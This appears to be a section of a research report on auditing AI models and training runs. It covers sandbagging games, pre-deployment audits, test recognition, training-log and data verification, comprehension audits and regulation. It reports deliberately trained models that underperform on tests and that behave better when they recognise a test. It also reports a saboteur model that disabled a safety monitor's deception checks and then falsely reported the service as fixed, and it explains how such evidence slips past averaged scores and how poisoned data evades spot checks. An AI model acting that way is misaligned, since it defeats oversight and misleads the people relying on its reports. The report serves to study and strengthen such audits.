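Every AuditBench model has a planted trait, so an agent is never wrong to report a problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a game that also penalised false alarms. A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it can, which could hide a dangerous ability.

One team made five models. Two sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on some tests, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internals, and classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and classified all three harmless ones as sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right, fewer than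 the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

The game had only one team of auditors and very few models, so it can't give a reliable success rate. The team that trained the models was also trying to fool the auditors, which makes its models harder to catch than many that go wrong by accident. AuditBench's models are probably easier to catch in one way, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in their activations. None of these success rates is therefore a good estimate of the chance that an audit would catch a fault in a frontier model.

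Auditors in a game also usually know that someone has planted a hidden trait, so they have a reason to keep looking. In a real audit, finding nothing could mean that the model is fine or that the search was too short.

### Evidence lost in the averages

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The test covered three Claude models they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two that weren't saboteurs. When asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur switched off the monitor's checks for deception and reported that the service was working again.

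Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. One experienced researcher, who didn't know which models were which, had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. Petri's overall reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteur models.

The evidence against the other two was there. The summaries and scores of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but it got lost when the software combined thousands of them. Suppose an ordinary transcript scores 3 out of 10 for bad behaviour, and 20 of 2,100 show clear sabotage and score 10. The average rises by only

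(20 ÷ 2,100) × 7 ≈ 0.07

The models that weren't saboteurs also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made such a small difference even harder to see. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

This is good evidence that the audit can catch a model that makes no effort to hide sabotage, but much weaker evidence that it can catch subtle sabotage that looks like honest mistakes. Even with no concealment, the researcher missed some evidence. One of the saboteurs continued the prompt "The next time I'm deployed" by writing that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

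### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of real situations of a certain kind, but recognises 90% of tests of that kind and always behaves well in those. It misbehaves in only 0.5% of tests, so there is a 37% chance that 200 tests reveal nothing wrong. If it never recognised a test, 200 tests would almost certainly reveal the harmful behaviour.

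Models' ability to recognise tests is already a problem for audits. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model recognises tests and reasons about being graded at significant rates, and doesn't always put this into words. Sonnet 5, another model from that month, expressed such recognition significantly more often than earlier models, according to its system card. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, Anthropic used NLAs and found signs of recognition in 16% of cases, though Claude never mentioned it.

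A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily hiding anything. Some tests are implausible, and the model might behave just as well in a real situation, but the test can no longer show whether it would. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic says it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, including scenarios about blackmail and murder, because the model so often recognised them as tests.

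More realistic tests should help. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make conversations more lifelike, along with 70 scenarios. Anthropic has also developed a score for how easily Petri's coding transcripts can be told apart from real ones. But a higher realism score wouldn't prove that a model mistook the test for real use, and models are getting better at noticing small clues.

Developers are fairly open about the limits of their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. In 2025, Anthropic cited its audits as part of the evidence that its models were unlikely to sabotage the company, and rated the risk from misaligned models as very low. By September 2026, it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low because incidents in cybersecurity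 evaluations had made the company less certain.

### Acting without knowing the cause

An audit can find a trait without showing which data, grader or setting produced it, and that can be enough to act on. The researcher in the sabotage game put the chance that each saboteur model was trying to harm Anthropic at more than 97% and would have tried hard to block its release. The researcher didn't need to know how the models were trained to decide this.

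Developers can sometimes fix a fault without finding out which models have it. In Taylor and colleagues' game, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also improved some of the harmless models, so it was an unreliable way to identify the sandbagging ones, but that hardly matters to a developer who only wants to measure what a model can do. The researchers recommend such training for now, though they warn that models that sandbag for their own reasons may be harder to fix than models trained to do it.

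If developers block or repair a model but reuse the data and graders that produced its hidden trait, the trait may come back in the next model, perhaps in a form that the same audit would miss.

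## Records, outside auditors and tests of human understanding

To stop a hidden trait from coming back, a company has to find out what produced it, and that depends on what people recorded during training. Outsiders also need a way to check whether those records are accurate.

### What to record

To reconstruct a run, a developer needs the exact data, code, settings and random seeds, plus checkpoints that include the optimizer's state. Several less obvious records would also have helped with faults described earlier.

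| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The data files that training actually read | Marin's team had fixed its code, but training used an old cached copy of the data |
| Every change during the run | Marin's team accidentally switched off a filter on large updates |
| The full text sent to each grader | Anthropic's graders received reasoning they weren't supposed to see |
| Every RL episode and its score | Running the same environments again gives different episodes |
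| The model that wrote each training answer | Olmo 3 learned to give in to users because of which models had written its data |
| Rejected variants and the reasons for rejecting them | Without them, nobody can compare the released model with the alternatives |

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single log for technical events and people's decisions. For pretraining, the log would cover the source and filtering of each part of the corpus, the dataset versions, the training settings and the evaluations on which the release was based. It would also record who approved the run or allowed an exception, and why. This kind of information is now often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and emails.

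Each entry in the log includes a hash, a short code that software computes from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches its contents. But a person who controls the whole log could edit entry 40 and recompute its hash and every later one, or delete the last ten entries. The company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside timestamping service. Hashes can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that nothing was left out.

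Ojewale and colleagues built a small demonstration that attaches to a training script and logs settings, seeds, scores and checkpoints, but not individual RL episodes or the text sent to graders. A separate tool asks people to enter their decisions and reasons. The researchers illustrate the approach with two invented cases, a bank's chatbot and a medical note-writer, but haven't tested it in a real investigation. They acknowledge that the log shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

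Interactive Training 2, the system that logs changes to a live run, gives a more detailed account of what happens between the start and end of training. The training code declares which settings people and agents may change. Their requests wait in a queue until the program reaches a safe point between steps. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, at 6:01:46 an agent asked for a checkpoint, and two seconds later the journal recorded that the program had saved one at step 200.

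The journal also contains the agent's plans and the lessons it wrote after each round of training. These help a reader follow the agent's decisions, but they are the agent's own account and may not give the real reasons. An investigator would still need separate records of the training data, and the journal won't include changes that someone makes directly in the code.

### Rerunning part of a run

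A company could fabricate a flawless log of a training run that never happened. Repeating every run in full would expose this, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government would then need as much computing power for audits as all the developers combined.

In most proposals, the auditor therefore reruns a few random segments. The developer saves checkpoints during training and publishes a hash of them, which commits the developer to those checkpoints without revealing them. The auditor chooses the segments only after the hash is published. For each one, the auditor loads the checkpoint at the start, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

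If 10% of segments are fake, an auditor who checks 29 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one fake, by the same formula as for sampling episodes. A single fake segment is much harder to find. Olmo 3's pretraining comes to about 7,000 segments of 100 steps each, so an auditor who reran 70 random segments would have a 1% chance of picking the fake one.

The comparison is also difficult because even an honest rerun may not give exactly the same parameters. Chips can add numbers in different orders, and they can also differ in how they calculate *a* × *b* + *c*. Some round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only at the end. With three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23 comes to 0 if the chip first rounds 1.2321 to 1.23, and to 0.0021 if it rounds only at the end. Different makes of chip can also produce different random numbers from the same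 seed. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain that the "deterministic mode" in most training software makes results repeatable on one machine but not across different hardware.

One solution is to allow small differences. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how far honest gradients diverge when the same training runs on different chips, then rejected any segment that diverged further. Their method caught every attack they tried, even with segments of 2,000 steps, and added 14.3% to the computation. In tests with fixed settings, it rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. If that rate applied independently to each segment, an honest developer who faced 100 checks would have up to a 39% chance of failing at least one. A failed check should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone alleges fraud. Deviations within the allowed difference will pass, though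 Su and colleagues tried to exploit this and failed.

Donaghy and colleagues instead removed the differences between chips by making every type add in the same order and round in the same way, then trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can rerun a step on an ordinary computer and check that every bit matches. No single ordinary computer could repeat the whole run, so they want many volunteers to check different steps. Fixing the order of additions slows down the calculations, and frontier models are far larger. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a compromise in which the developer records which way its chips rounded numbers near a rounding boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

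Another approach is to compare statistics from the run, such as the size of the gradient at each step, with those from a reference run that the auditor trains. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) found that this can expose some kinds of tampering, but that only rerunning segments of the training caught fabricated runs that reused genuine statistics. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training the model again, mostly because of the reference run. Rerunning the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the largest model they tested had only 500,000 parameters.

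Their procedure also checks only the runs that a developer submits. The developer can experiment beforehand without recording anything, so a verified run may still be the best of a hundred trials that no outsider knows about.

### Proving which data went in

Choi and colleagues add a test for training data that takes less compute. Just after a model trains on a document, its loss on that document is usually lower than on similar text it hasn't seen, and the difference then fades. An auditor can take 1% of the examples from each segment and check whether the loss fell when the developer says the model trained on them.

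They also make it hard to substitute a different dataset afterwards. The developer computes the run's random seed from the whole dataset, and the seed determines the order of the examples. Changing even one letter in the dataset would produce a different order, which wouldn't match the pattern of memorisation in the checkpoints. These tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. On a model with 124 million parameters, they exposed skipped data and records that joined two separate runs.

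The memorisation test can't detect undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know which text to test. Rerunning the right segment would reveal it, but a developer who adds a little data to a few segments will probably escape detection. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect planted backdoors for this reason. Their method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the developer can't fix the data in advance.

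Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, check for undeclared data by signing a record of every update and rerunning a random 1% of steps during training. Their system detected both added and removed data. With models of up to 2 billion parameters, it slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19. It assumes that the developer can't tamper with the program that signs the records.

In these tests, the altered data was spread evenly over the run. Suppose a developer secretly adds 250 poisoned documents, about as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. If each document goes into a different step, checking 1% of steps has a 92% chance of catching at least one. If all 250 go into the same step, the chance is 1%. All 250 would easily fit into one of Olmo 3's batches, though a backdoor learned in a single step might not last.

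All this requires developers to let someone else handle their data, code and parameters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing the reruns in a data centre that both sides trust, which could verify almost every property of a run.

An accurate record of a training run can still record a mistake. The code that mistakenly showed the models' reasoning to Anthropic's graders ran as written, so rerunning those steps would have given matching results, and the run would have passed the check.

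### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for AI research understand it. Their comprehension audits resemble the oral examination for a doctorate, except that a team takes them together. They would work like this:

1. Auditors inside the company follow its code, experiments and plans. They choose a piece of work, such as a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, which may include hundreds of agent runs. They choose some work at random and some because it is important or seems to have had little human attention.
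2. They study the code, results and records of decisions without telling the team.
3. They call the team to an interview at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram. It might last up to 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. Team members must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For each important part of the work, at least one person has to be able to explain the design, the code and the process. A single critical gap is enough for a failure.
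5. After a failure, the team stops developing that work. The company also pauses the release and internal use of anything that depends on it until the team has fixed the gap. Repeated failures cost the unit its right to release anything. Teams can appeal, but the halt stays in force meanwhile.

An auditor could have asked the teams behind Anthropic's faulty environments exactly what text their graders received. If someone had answered "only the final output", an auditor who had read the code could have spotted the mistake. But this would have worked only if the auditors had chosen to examine those environments.

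If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. But a quarter is a very high failure rate. If 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and it takes 90 audits to reach 99%.

The audits require only the industry's usual level of understanding of why models behave as they do, so a team could pass without knowing why its model keeps mentioning goblins. The audits are better suited to finding work that no person understands than to explaining a finished model.

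Nobody has tried these audits yet. The proposed pilot would run 22 audits over three months and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours per audit, plus 150 hours of staff time. At that scale, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a frontier company, but few people have the expertise to do the audits. The estimate excludes training the auditors and giving them access. It also excludes the cost of halting work, because the pilot wouldn't impose any halts.

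Auditors' independence is harder to secure, because auditors who rely on a company for income or access have a reason to pass it. The strongest remedy Bodkin and colleagues propose is for governments to require audits and stop companies from choosing their own auditors.

Another objection is that staff could become scapegoats for a company that pushes them to hand more and more work to agents. Bodkin and colleagues would grade the team as a whole and forbid punishment for a poor result. That would help, but if a failure delays a major launch, coworkers will know whose work caused it, regardless of the rules on blame.

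The pilot may not show whether the interviews work. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that finding no gaps could mean either that staff understand their work or that the questions were too easy.

### What outsiders have seen so far

Outside reviewers have already changed what the public knows about some company claims. METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with access to some unpublished material. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

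Someone who read only the conclusion would have missed this disagreement. But METR was reviewing an argument about risk, not reconstructing how Anthropic had trained the model. Redwood Research came closer to examining a training run when it reviewed OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning, but it worked from the company's draft findings. METR's later investigation inside OpenAI didn't cover training.

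Independent evaluators may get better access. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving them access similar to an employee's, though neither commitment includes testing what staff understand. Both companies' model development is also certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors for this standard check whether management processes exist, and a company can have a code review process even if few people read the code carefully.

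Regulators could also ask companies for regular figures. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies report some measures to governments in confidence, including how they divide their computing power, how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. These figures could help a regulator decide where to look, but they wouldn't explain a particular training run.

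### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose some information about training. They must publish a summary of their training content and keep technical documentation of the training process, including the main design choices and the reasons for them. Regulators can request this documentation. These duties apply only to models that a developer puts on the EU market, so they wouldn't cover a research model that never leaves the company, like those in OpenAI's runs in May and June 2026. The public summary also isn't detailed enough to reveal a few hundred planted documents.

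The Act separately requires automatic logs for high-risk AI systems. Ojewale and colleagues say these logs are meant to let regulators check whether a system operated as intended, so they mostly cover its use after training.

State laws in the US focus on a company's safety practices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also requires frameworks, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*. Neither reporting duty requires a company to keep the records needed to reconstruct a training run, although a whistleblower could reveal what happened in one.

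Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 article by the law firm Morrison Foerster. How much these audits reveal about training will probably depend on what each company promises in its safety framework and how much access the auditors get.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under it to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to a September Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline.
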